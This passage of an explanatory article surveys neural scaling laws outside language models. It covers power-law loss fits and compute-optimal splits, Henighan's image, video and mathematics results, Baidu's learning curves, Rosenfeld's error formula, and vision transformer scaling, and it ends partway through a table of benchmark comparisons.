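# Scaling laws outside language models: images, video, Minecraft, robots and other domains

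## What a scaling law is and what would make it general

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a neural network's error falls as its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it increases. Developers use scaling laws to plan large training runs. They train a set of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to predict how well a model trained with a hundred or a thousand times more computing power should perform. The best-known scaling laws describe language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, but since 2020 researchers have looked for similar regularities in models that generate images and video, play Minecraft, control robots or predict the shapes of proteins. Some of this work produced a formula, while some found only a scaling trend, meaning that bigger models did better but nobody fitted a curve. Whether these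 results together amount to a general principle depends on how one defines the principle, and people often use "scaling" to mean quite different things.

### Loss and the power law

The error here is the loss, written L, which training is meant to reduce. For a model that predicts the next item in a sequence, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the item that actually came next, averaged over many items. A model that always gives the right item a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and a perfect predictor has a loss of zero.

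The loss falls as three quantities grow. The number of parameters, N, is the number of adjustable values in the network. The amount of data, D, is usually measured in tokens, the units into which a tokenizer cuts text, images or other material. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOPs.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, a study of images, video, paired text and images, and mathematical problems, wrote the relation in the form that later work has mostly kept:

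L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is whichever of N, D or C the researcher varies while the other two are plentiful. L∞ is the irreducible loss, the error that no amount of scale removes. For example, even the best possible predictor of fair coin flips has a loss of 0.69 nats per flip, because the flips are random. The rest of the formula is the reducible loss, which shrinks as x grows. The exponent α sets how fast it shrinks, and x₀ is the value of x at which the reducible loss equals 1. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −α. The formula is empirical, and theories of why power laws should arise were developed separately.

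If the exponent for compute is 0.1, multiplying compute by k multiplies the reducible loss by k^(−0.1). Halving the reducible loss then requires k^0.1 = 2, so k = 2^10, or 1,024. If the irreducible loss is 2.0 and the model's loss is 3.0, increasing compute about a thousandfold lowers the loss to 2.5, and another thousandfold increase lowers it to 2.25. Small differences in the exponent greatly change the compute required. Halving the reducible loss takes 32 times the compute if the exponent is 0.2, and about a million times if it is 0.05.

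### Dividing compute between model and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the approximation that nearly everyone uses for this trade-off, C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations in training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When a transformer, the standard network design for language, processes a token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six per parameter per token. The estimate leaves out the operations that increase with the length of the input, which are a small share of the total as long as the network is wide compared with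 that length.

With C fixed, doubling N halves D. A model that is too small cannot absorb the data, and one that is too large gets too little of it, so somewhere in between lies the compute-optimal split, the one with the lowest loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, extended the power law to both quantities at once:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

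E is the irreducible loss. The A term is the penalty for a finite model, and the B term is the penalty for finite training. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero shows that the optimum is where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best model size therefore grows as C^a, with a = β/(α+β), and the best amount of data grows as C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and the best model size and amount of data grow in equal proportion as compute increases.

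Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways, which the studies of other domains have since borrowed.

- The frontier of training curves. They trained models of 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, plotted loss against compute for all of them, and took the lower edge of the whole bundle. At 1,500 points along that edge they noted which model was best, then fitted a power law to the winners. This gave a = 0.50.
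- IsoFLOP profiles. They fixed nine compute budgets and, within each, trained models of many sizes. Loss plotted against size forms a valley. A parabola fitted to the valley locates its lowest point, and a power law through the nine lowest points gave a = 0.49.
- A parametric fit. They fitted all five constants of the formula above to every run at once and calculated the optimum from them, which gave a = 0.46.

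Each method has a weakness. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* that the frontier method needs runs that continue past the point where a model is the best choice for its budget. The parametric fit needs less compute but assumes the shape of the curves. The isoFLOP method fits a parabola to a valley that is not exactly parabolic. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that when α and β differ, the fitted minimum sits slightly to one side of the true one, even on data without noise. The offset is the same at every budget, so the method gets the exponent a right but recommends the wrong sizes. This does little harm for language, where the two exponents are close. The exponents are further apart for two models that mix text with audio or images, and in simulations that also placed the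 sampled sizes off-centre, the error wasted 8 to 10 percent of a very large budget. The isoFLOP method is therefore likely to work somewhat less well on other kinds of data than on text.

### What the language studies found, and why they disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while the amount of data grows only as C^0.27. This meant that most new compute should go into bigger models, and developers acted on it. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of data, barely more than one token per parameter.

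Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found that parameters and training tokens should both grow as roughly C^0.5. Their projections work out at about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one of 10 billion. To test this, they used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0, and did better on nearly everything else they tried. This is a good held-out test of the split between parameters and data, but it is only one test, and they noted that they had no runs at intermediate scales. The rule of 20 also considers only the compute used in training. Developers of small and medium-sized models now routinely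 use well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which training takes smaller and smaller steps. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every run, which put short runs at a disadvantage. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that the schedule mattered little. They rebuilt the older experiment and corrected it one step at a time, starting from an exponent of 0.84, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's group had measured before adjusting for batch size. Counting the computation in the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase of training that had been too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Matching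 the schedule to each run lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the optimiser separately for each model size, with the schedule correction removed, gave 0.50.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement to how parameters are counted. Kaplan's group had left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table is a negligible part of a large model but can be half of a small one. When Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's formula, dropped the embeddings and simulated models in Kaplan's size range, they recovered an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the counting less weight. They counted parameters in six different ways and got a reasonable law each time, but whether they found a law at all depended on how many training settings they tried per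 model size. They couldn't fit one with 4 settings, but could fit one accurately with 256. They were testing whether a usable law appears, rather than what split of compute between model size and data it implies, so the accounts can all be partly right. All of them trace the problem to small models, which are what most studies outside language have the compute to train.

The two studies also reported loss exponents that look incompatible, about 0.05 for Kaplan and 0.15 for Hoffmann. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper that surveys such exponents, attributes the gap to the irreducible loss. Kaplan's formula has no constant for it, so its exponent describes the total loss, while Hoffmann's describes only the reducible part. Exponents from different domains are comparable only if their formulas treat this constant the same way.

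The split for language is also disputed. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues redid Hoffmann's parametric fit and corrected its constants, which raised the exponent a from 0.46 to 0.51. *Skaling* (2026) adds another exponent to the formula so that the model and data terms interact. At the largest budgets, its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters differs from the older formula's by a factor of a hundred.

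### Why fresh data matters

Hoffmann's runs all used less than one epoch (one full pass through the available text). Researchers prefer this because a model trained on each example only once cannot gain by memorising it, so the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on new data. D is then both the number of tokens processed and the number of different tokens. When examples repeat, these two numbers differ, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

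Repeating training data a few times does little harm. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared language models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text and found that a token in the second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. On average, repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models trained on 300. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the harm grows more than proportionally with the number of repetitions. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), a study of networks that predict the forces between atoms, a power law held for the early passes over a small dataset and then broke down.

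Heavy repetition of training data can even make larger models perform worse than smaller ones. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured how the best achievable loss changed with size. With 60,000 training images, the loss improved up to about 250,000 parameters and then got worse. Hoffmann's formula cannot reproduce this result, because in it a larger model is always better for a given amount of data. Robot demonstrations and laboratory measurements are far scarcer than web text, so a disappointing curve in those fields may reflect a shortage of data and not show whether scaling works there.

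### Loss is not performance

Downstream performance is a model's success at the tasks people use it for, such as answering questions, producing a convincing picture or crafting a tool in a game. It is related to loss, but only loosely, because loss averages over every token, most of which have no bearing on a given task, and because a task may require many correct steps in a row. If an agent needs twenty steps and each succeeds independently 80 percent of the time, it finishes about 1 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step it finishes 12 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. Steady improvement in each prediction can therefore leave task success near zero for a long time and then raise it sharply.

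Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed loss smoothly and predictably in only 18 of them (39 percent). In the others, performance was erratic, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or went down. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better. However, according to research that *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on, two models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data. The two findings are compatible, because loss may determine a model's abilities even if no one can calculate those abilities beforehand.

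The distinction also affects which results are comparable. Language researchers mostly report loss, while Pearce and colleagues observe that researchers working on robots and game-playing agents have mostly reported success at tasks. A success rate that rises across three model sizes is a different kind of evidence from a loss curve fitted across a thousandfold range of compute, even if both are called "scaling".

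### Four things a general principle could mean

The phrase "a general scaling principle" can stand for at least four claims, each of which asks for more than the one before:

1. More scale usually helps.
2. Loss follows a predictable formula in every domain.
3. The exponents, or the best split of compute, are the same everywhere.
4. Downstream performance follows a predictable course too.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) made a well-known form of the claim that scale usually helps. He concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, while most specialists were still trying to build in human understanding. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of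 words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors. The lesson is bitter because researchers' own expertise helps in the short run but later holds the work back. Sutton's argument compares methods over decades, covers search as much as learning, and contains no formula, so it can hold despite many exceptions. A scaling trend is enough to support this argument but cannot establish a stronger claim, however steep the trend is.

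It is riskier to claim that loss follows a predictable formula in every domain than in just one. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that their equation might fit other generative tasks. For the general claim to hold, the equation must keep the same form across domains, though its constants may differ. A close fit is weak support, because a curve with three adjustable constants will pass near a handful of points from almost any smooth decline. Fitting the curve to small training runs and then correctly predicting the loss of a much larger one gives better support.

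The claim that the numbers themselves are universal can mean that loss falls at the same rate in every domain or that the best way to divide the compute budget is the same, and the two are easily confused. Henighan and colleagues were describing the budget when they called the exponents for the best model size "nearly universal" across their domains. Each such exponent, a = β/(α+β), depends only on the ratio of α to β, so two domains can share the same split and still improve at very different rates. If α and β are both 0.1, or both 0.4, compute divides evenly, but the reducible loss falls as C^-0.05 in the first case and C^-0.2 in the second. Halving it takes about a million times the compute in the first domain and 32 times in the second.

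Most people want to predict downstream performance, and a scaling law for loss isn't enough to do that, even if its exponents are the same in every domain. It also takes a regular relationship between loss and success at the task, which in language held for 18 of 46 tasks. Developers could therefore predict the next robot model's loss accurately and still not know whether it will pick up a cup.

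## One architecture tested on images, video and mathematics

Kaplan's group had conjectured that their equation might also describe models of other kinds of data. Henighan and colleagues, including several of the same OpenAI researchers, tested this before the end of 2020. They trained the transformer that had worked for text on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems, changing little except its width, depth and learning rate. Their models ranged from about 12,000 to 3.2 billion parameters, although they didn't train the largest size in every domain. Since the architecture and the training objective stayed the same, differences between the fitted curves should come mainly from the data.

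### Turning pictures and sums into tokens

A model that predicts the next item needs its data as a sequence. Henighan and colleagues shrank about 100 million web images to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels and listed the pixels row by row, with three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel's red, green and blue. Each number was one token. An 8×8 image became 192 tokens and a 32×32 image became 3,072, which is why the images had to be so small.

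Two versions of a VQ-VAE, a separate network that compresses a picture into a grid of codes from a fixed list, encoded the 64×64 images, one using 256 codes per image and the other 1,024. The 256-code version also encoded video frame by frame, so a 16-frame clip became 4,096 tokens. The video dataset was small, with about 700,000 clips totalling 100 hours, or roughly 3 billion tokens. Every model trained for at least 250,000 steps. For video, that many steps covers 131 billion tokens, or about 45 passes over the dataset. In the same number of steps, an image model trained on only 32 million of its 100 million pictures. Unlike the image fits, the video fit therefore relies mostly on repeated data.

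A program generated the mathematics problems, which covered topics including algebra, arithmetic, calculus and probability. The model read them one character at a time, and only the characters of the answer counted towards the loss. For language, Henighan and colleagues reused results from GPT-3 and from Kaplan's group.

### How fast the loss fell

In each new domain, loss followed a power law in compute plus a constant. The table gives the main fits and the effect of ten times more compute, calculated from the exponent.

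| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Compute exponent | Fall in reducible loss from 10× compute | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% | 0.64 |
| Images, 16×16 | 2.64 | 0.16 | 31% | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% | 0.65 |
| Images, 64×64, as 256 codes | 4.09 | 0.11 | 22% | 0.64 |
| Images, 64×64, as 1,024 codes | 3.17 | 0.12 | 24% | 0.70 |
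| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 32% | 0.69 |
| Language | none fitted | 0.048 | 10% (of total loss) | 0.73 |

The fit for language has no constant term for irreducible loss, which makes language look like by far the slowest domain to improve with compute. Pearce and Song give an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178 when the constant is included, as in Hoffmann's formula. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes 30 to 34 percent of the reducible loss in language, about as much as in mathematics and more than in 32×32 images.

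The percentages for images can mislead in the other direction. At one petaflop-day of compute (8.6×10^19 operations), the fitted reducible loss for 32×32 images is 0.14 nats per token, on top of an irreducible 2.21. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss to 0.11, which reduces the total loss by just over 1 percent.

The exponent also drops from 0.19 to 0.10 when the resolution of the same photographs increases from 8×8 to 32×32 pixels. The exponent for images therefore depends on their resolution and encoding.

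These fits are good over a wide range, with some exceptions. The smallest models did worse than the trend on video and on the larger images, perhaps because they could not keep track of positions in such long sequences. In mathematics, the loss on the training problems deviated from a power law, and the row in the table is for a test on harder problems. Henighan and colleagues also left two types of probability problem out of that test, because larger models had higher loss on them, despite higher accuracy.

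They did not hold back a larger run to check the fits, but later researchers did so for similar models. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, trained transformers to predict 32×32 images pixel by pixel and extrapolated to five times the largest budget in their fit. They forecast that a model of that size would support 46.39 percent accuracy at classifying photographs, and the measured accuracy was 46.41 percent. This was a real test of the fit, though a fivefold extrapolation is short compared with the thousandfold ones that developers would like to make. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted a law to models of text, images and audio and forecast nine losses in three runs outside the fit. Eight of the forecasts were within 2.6 percent of the measured losses.

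### What the constant might mean

Henighan and colleagues proposed a meaning for the two parts of the formula. If P is the true distribution of the data and Q is the model's, the cross-entropy loss splits exactly into two terms:

L = S(P) + D_KL(P‖Q)

S(P) is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that remains even when P is known. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P and is zero only when the two are identical. On this reading, the fitted constant estimates the entropy, and the reducible loss estimates the divergence, which is how much the model still has to learn.

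The equation is true, but matching its terms to those of the fit assumes that a transformer with unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute, would reproduce P exactly. If it did not, the constant would include the remaining gap and overstate the entropy. The match also assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the largest run.

For 8×8 images the fitted constant is 602 nats per image, and models of about a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. Henighan and colleagues concluded that these models may be nearly perfect at that resolution. By their fit, getting within one nat would take about 1,900 petaflop-days for 8×8 images, roughly half the compute of GPT-3. It would take 1.7×10^10 petaflop-days for 16×16 images and an infeasible 2.7×10^26 for 32×32 images. They add that practical tasks do not need a perfect model of the distribution.

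Henighan and colleagues also varied the amount of data, and the result supports this reading. They estimated the constant at 599 nats for 8×8 images, within half a percent of the 602 nats they estimated from compute. However, the reducible loss at one petaflop-day is only about 4 nats per image, so a 3-nat difference nearly doubles the estimate of what is left to learn.

The mathematics results fit poorly with the interpretation of the fitted constant as the data's true entropy. A problem determines its answer, so the true entropy is zero, but the constant is 0.14 nats when compute varies and 0.28 nats when model size varies. The test problems were harder than the training problems, so the constant may reflect the models' failure to generalize to them.

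Henighan and colleagues compared the loss on a caption with and without its 32×32 picture and found that the picture lowered the loss by about 8 nats. Their best model's loss was about 3.4 nats per word, so the picture provided about as much information as two or three words.

### Was the 0.7 exponent universal?

Henighan and colleagues were most surprised to find that, in every domain, the best model size grew as roughly C^0.7, where C is compute, while the amount of data grew as only C^0.3. They concluded that developers should use most of any new compute to train larger models, whatever the type of data.

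The fitted exponents run from 0.64 to 0.75, which is close for such different data. When compute rises a thousandfold, the model should be 83 times larger if the exponent is 0.64 and 178 times larger if it is 0.75. Some of the spread is probably noise, since the three pixel resolutions gave 0.64, 0.75 and 0.65, with no steady trend as resolution changed.

But the agreement between domains is weak evidence that 0.7 is the right number, because a method that inflates the exponent in every domain would also produce agreement. Henighan and colleagues used much the same method as Kaplan's group, who found an exponent of 0.73 for language that later work revised to about 0.5. Both groups used one long schedule and a long warm-up, and left embeddings out of the parameter count. Henighan's smallest model for 32×32 images has about 12,000 counted parameters, but it also stores 32 numbers for each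 of 3,072 positions, which adds about 98,000 uncounted ones. In the model with 400 million parameters, the same omission is under 1 percent.

Yan and colleagues repeated the measurement for 32×32 images using isoFLOP profiles and got 0.55, compared with 0.65 for Henighan's group. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's single long schedule. Porian and colleagues found that the schedule was only a minor cause in language, so Yan's group may have corrected the value properly but misidentified the source of the error. The two image studies also used different photographs, and Yan's group used one token per pixel while Henighan's used three.

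Better methods also revealed differences between image resolutions. When Yan and colleagues chose the model size that gave the best classification accuracy, the exponent rose from 0.46 at 16×16 pixels to 0.53 at 32×32 and 0.66 at 64×64. At 32×32, the best ratio was over 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in language, so two domains can have nearly the same exponent and still need very different amounts of data.

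Two studies have since compared several kinds of data within one family of models:

- Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, fitted Hoffmann's formula to seven kinds of data, using models of 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Their constants imply exponents for the best model size of 0.41 for molecules, 0.44 for speech, 0.50 for images and 0.55 for text. The speed of improvement varied much more. Halving the reducible loss takes about 60 times the compute for computer code and about 40,000 times for images.
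- Khandelwal and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. They found 0.50 for text, 0.50 for images and 0.62 for audio. An earlier audio study that they cite had 0.37. They warn that their numbers probably depend on the tokenizers, and Pearce and colleagues found such a dependence in video-game data, where Henighan's group had seen none.

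Later results do not support the exponent of 0.7, but most of the newer values still roughly agree with one another, lying within about 0.1 of 0.5. Equal growth of model and data is therefore a fair first guess for a new domain, though the two audio results show that the exponent is not universal.

### Classification and harder problems

Henighan and colleagues used 32×32 images to test whether larger models still offer a benefit once the total loss flattens near its constant. They removed the output layer from each trained image model, averaged the activity of its last internal layer over all the pixels, and fed the result to a new single-layer classifier. They then trained the whole network further to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For comparison, they trained identical networks on classification alone.

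Pre-training on images made almost no difference to small models but helped large ones a great deal, while large networks trained only on labels began to overfit. The pre-trained models' classification loss and error rate both fell as a power law in model size, and continued to fall well past 10 million parameters, where the generative loss had nearly reached its constant term. Henighan and colleagues suggest that much of the meaning of a picture lies in the "last few bits" of loss. This is plausible, because most of the loss comes from fine variations in colour, and knowing that a shape is a dog improves the prediction of only some pixels. They also offer a more modest explanation, that pre-training protects large networks from overfitting. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, but under either one, a flattening generative loss is not a good reason to stop scaling.

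Henighan and colleagues trained the mathematics models on generated problems of difficulty levels 3 to 10 and tested them on levels up to 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only to the extent that they did better on the training problems. A small and a large model with the same training loss performed almost equally at every level, so size gave no additional ability to extrapolate. Similarly, when image models trained on web photographs had to predict ImageNet pictures, their loss on the new pictures depended only on their loss on the old ones. This is discouraging, but it makes performance easier to forecast, because the training loss predicts the other results.

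### Two laws that cannot both hold

The paper also reports a contradiction between two of its scaling laws, which Kaplan's group had already found in language models. One law gives the lowest loss a model can reach with a given amount of data, however much compute it uses. The other gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and the rule for the best model size then determines how much data that compute will process. For 16×16 images, the best size grows as C^0.74, where C is compute, so data grows only as C^0.26 and doubles when compute increases about 15 times. Because data grows so slowly, the loss predicted from compute falls faster than the minimum set by the data law, and eventually drops below it.

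Henighan and colleagues suspected that the compute law eventually stops holding. Larger models learn more from each example, so a single pass over the data comes closer to extracting everything in it. Once nothing is left to extract, only more data helps. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the scaling inconsistency* (2020), compares this to a quarry, where better machinery removes stone faster but can't remove more than the quarry holds. He expected developers to start using more of their compute to train on additional data at around the scale of GPT-3.

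Developers did so, though mainly because Hoffmann's group showed that they should have been doing it already. The revised exponents also remove much of the contradiction. Henighan and colleagues note that changing the exponent for model size by 5 percent moves the crossing point a long way. With an exponent of 0.55, data grows as C^0.45 instead of C^0.26, and the loss predicted by the data law falls much faster as compute increases. The contradiction cannot arise in Hoffmann's formula, because the loss always includes the full penalty for finite data plus a penalty for finite model size.

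## Image and speech recognition

Hoffmann's formula, which has separate penalties for finite model size and finite data, had already appeared in a 2019 study, mostly of image classifiers. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had measured power laws in image classifiers and speech recognisers in 2017, more than two years before Kaplan's group published its results on language models.

A recogniser labels a picture or transcribes a recording, and researchers usually score it by its error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong. Unlike cross-entropy, a classifier's error rate has a ceiling, because a random guess is sometimes right. In practice it also has a floor above zero, because some of the reference answers are wrong. Curves of error against scale therefore flatten at both ends, and scale may still be improving the recogniser where the curve is flat.

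### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time. In each domain they took a leading model and a large dataset, and cut the dataset into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. For each subset they searched for the model size with the lowest error on a fixed validation set. They fitted the results with a power law that had no constant term, so the exponents below describe the total error.

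| Task | Training data | Measure | Data exponent | Fall in error from 10× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | up to 4.5 million sentences | error per token | 0.128 | 26% |
| Language, by word | 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word corpus | cross-entropy | 0.066 | 14% |
| Language, by character | 0.01% to 4% of the same corpus | cross-entropy | 0.094 | 19% |
| Images | 1 to 800 pictures per class | top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% |
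| Images | same | top-5 error | 0.488 | 67% |
| Images | same | cross-entropy | 0.35 | 55% |
| Speech | up to 11,940 hours | error per character | 0.299 | 50% |

Top-5 error counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The three image rows come from the same networks and ImageNet pictures, so the choice of measure alone can raise the exponent by more than half. As in Henighan's results, the missing constant makes language appear to improve more slowly than it does.

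Changing the network's design moved the curve up or down but barely changed its slope. Two quite different speech models had the same exponent to within 1 percent. Theory at the time mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the exponents they measured were smaller.

"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" divides a learning curve into three regions. In the small-data region, a model does no better than guessing, as happened on ImageNet with fewer than about 25 pictures per class. In the power-law region, each new training example improves the model's predictions on unseen data. In the irreducible-error region, the curve levels off at a floor, which the paper attributes to randomness in the data and other causes such as mislabelling. The experiments reached this region only in toy problems. A model of fixed size can level off much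 sooner because it runs out of capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

The evidence is impressively broad, but each curve is fairly short. On ImageNet, the power law holds from about 25 to 800 pictures per class, a factor of 32. When their language models deviated from the power law at large data sizes, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor training settings and searched for better ones, which usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it biases the results towards the power law, because they did not scrutinise the points that already fit it as closely.

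### Predicting error from model and data together

Baidu's method required a new search for the best model at every data size. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, looked for a formula that would give the error for any combination of model and data. They trained networks on six image datasets and three text datasets, changing width and data together and leaving the other settings alone. On ImageNet, the networks ranged from about 6,000 to 25.5 million parameters. The core of their formula, e, has the form that Hoffmann's group later used for loss. To keep the error from exceeding ε₀, the level of random guessing, they placed e inside a second function, which simplifies to

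error = ε₀ · e / √(e² + η²)

For a tiny model or dataset, e is much larger than η, so the fraction is close to 1 and the error is close to ε₀, which is 99.9 percent for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Once e is much smaller than η, the error is proportional to e and so follows the ordinary law. They chose this second function for convenience and did not claim it was the true form.

They also fitted the formula to ImageNet runs with at most a sixteenth of the full model's parameters and an eighth of the images, then used it to predict the error of larger runs left out of the fit. The predictions differed from the measured errors by 4.5 percent on average, or about one percentage point for a model with a 25 percent error rate. The largest run used roughly 128 times the compute of the largest one in the fit, a much longer extrapolation than the fivefold one by Yan's group, though the runs were small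 in absolute terms.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then worked out which combination of model size and data reaches a given error with the least compute. The same condition gives the compute-optimal split in Hoffmann's formula, which was published more than two years later. Neither formula can describe overfitting. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) add terms for overfitting and for badly chosen training settings. They report considerably more accurate extrapolations, but their formula has many more constants.

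### Vision transformers

Baidu's image classifiers were ResNets, networks that slide small filters across a picture. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The vision transformer matched the accuracy of ResNets with a quarter to half of the compute, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off.

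Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained vision transformers with 5 million to nearly 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images. Compute ranged from less than one to more than 10,000 core-days on Google's TPU chips. The largest dataset, JFT-3B, is private to Google and has about 30,000 kinds of label, which a semi-automatic process assigned with some mistakes. They tested each model on ImageNet in two ways. In the few-shot test, they froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs, typically using 10 labelled images per class. In the fine-tuning test, they trained the whole network further on all of ImageNet's labelled images, about 1,300 per class.

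The best error rate at each level of compute followed a plain power law across more than two orders of magnitude, but flattened at both ends. They therefore added two constants:

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant d keeps the error finite at zero compute, where it equals a·d^(−b) + c. Without d, the formula would give an infinite error there, even though a model that always predicts the most common class is right some of the time. Zhai and colleagues note that c cannot be interpreted as the entropy of the data, unlike the corresponding constant for Henighan's generative models, because E is an error rate, not a log-probability.

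The same form fitted a second set of models, trained on 1 million to 13 million public images. It fitted less well on a test of cat and dog breeds, and the researchers acknowledge that the law may not be universal. They did not use it to predict the results of a larger run, so the close fit is only weak support for the law. The exponents also differ between studies. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023), a successor to *Scaling Vision Transformers*, puts the exponent for data at about 0.65, twice Baidu's figure for top-1 error, though the two studies used different networks, images and tests.

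Increasing either model size or the amount of data helped less when the other was small. A model with 5.5 million parameters reached 51.6 percent accuracy in the 10-picture test after long training on 30 million images, and 52.1 percent after equally long training on 3 billion. For a model with 303 million parameters, the same increase in data raised accuracy from 67.2 to 81.5 percent. On the smaller dataset, this larger model peaked at 72.2 percent after about 55 passes over the data, then got worse as training continued to about 550 passes.

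The largest model, ViT-G, reached 90.45 percent accuracy on ImageNet when fine-tuned on all the labels. This was a record at the time, but only a quarter of a point above the previous one. The benefit of scale was much clearer when labels were scarce. With 10 labelled pictures per class, ViT-G reached 84.86 percent, more than 5 points above the previous best vision transformer, and with one picture per class it reached 69.52 percent.

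### Noisy labels and saturated benchmarks

Wrong labels in a benchmark are enough to make the curve bend. Suppose that a share ρ of the test labels is wrong, and that a model's true error rate is e. On the correctly labelled pictures, the model gets a share e wrong. On the others it nearly always loses the mark, because a right answer disagrees with the label and a wrong answer seldom matches the same mistake among 1,000 classes. The measured error is then

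measured error ≈ ρ + (1 − ρ)e

If a model's true error e falls as a power law and a fraction ρ of the benchmark's labels is wrong, the measured error follows a power law plus the constant ρ. With 5 percent of labels wrong, halving the true error from 10 to 5 percent lowers the measured error from 14.5 to 9.75 percent, a fall of a third. The next halving lowers the measured error by only a quarter, and the one after that by a sixth, so the benchmark increasingly understates the model's steady improvement. Pictures that contain several objects but have only one label cause a similar effect.

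A flat curve on one benchmark is poor evidence that recognition has stopped improving. Corrected labels or a harder test can help show whether it has. Zhai and colleagues used several such tests to compare ViT-G with BiT-L, an earlier ResNet with half as many parameters and a tenth as many training images.

| Test | BiT-L accuracy | ViT-G accuracy | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original labels | 87.54% | 90.45% | 23% |
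| ImageNet, reassessed labels (ReaL) | 90.54% | 90.81% | 3% |
| ObjectNet, everyday objects in unusual poses | 58.7% | 70.53% | 29% |

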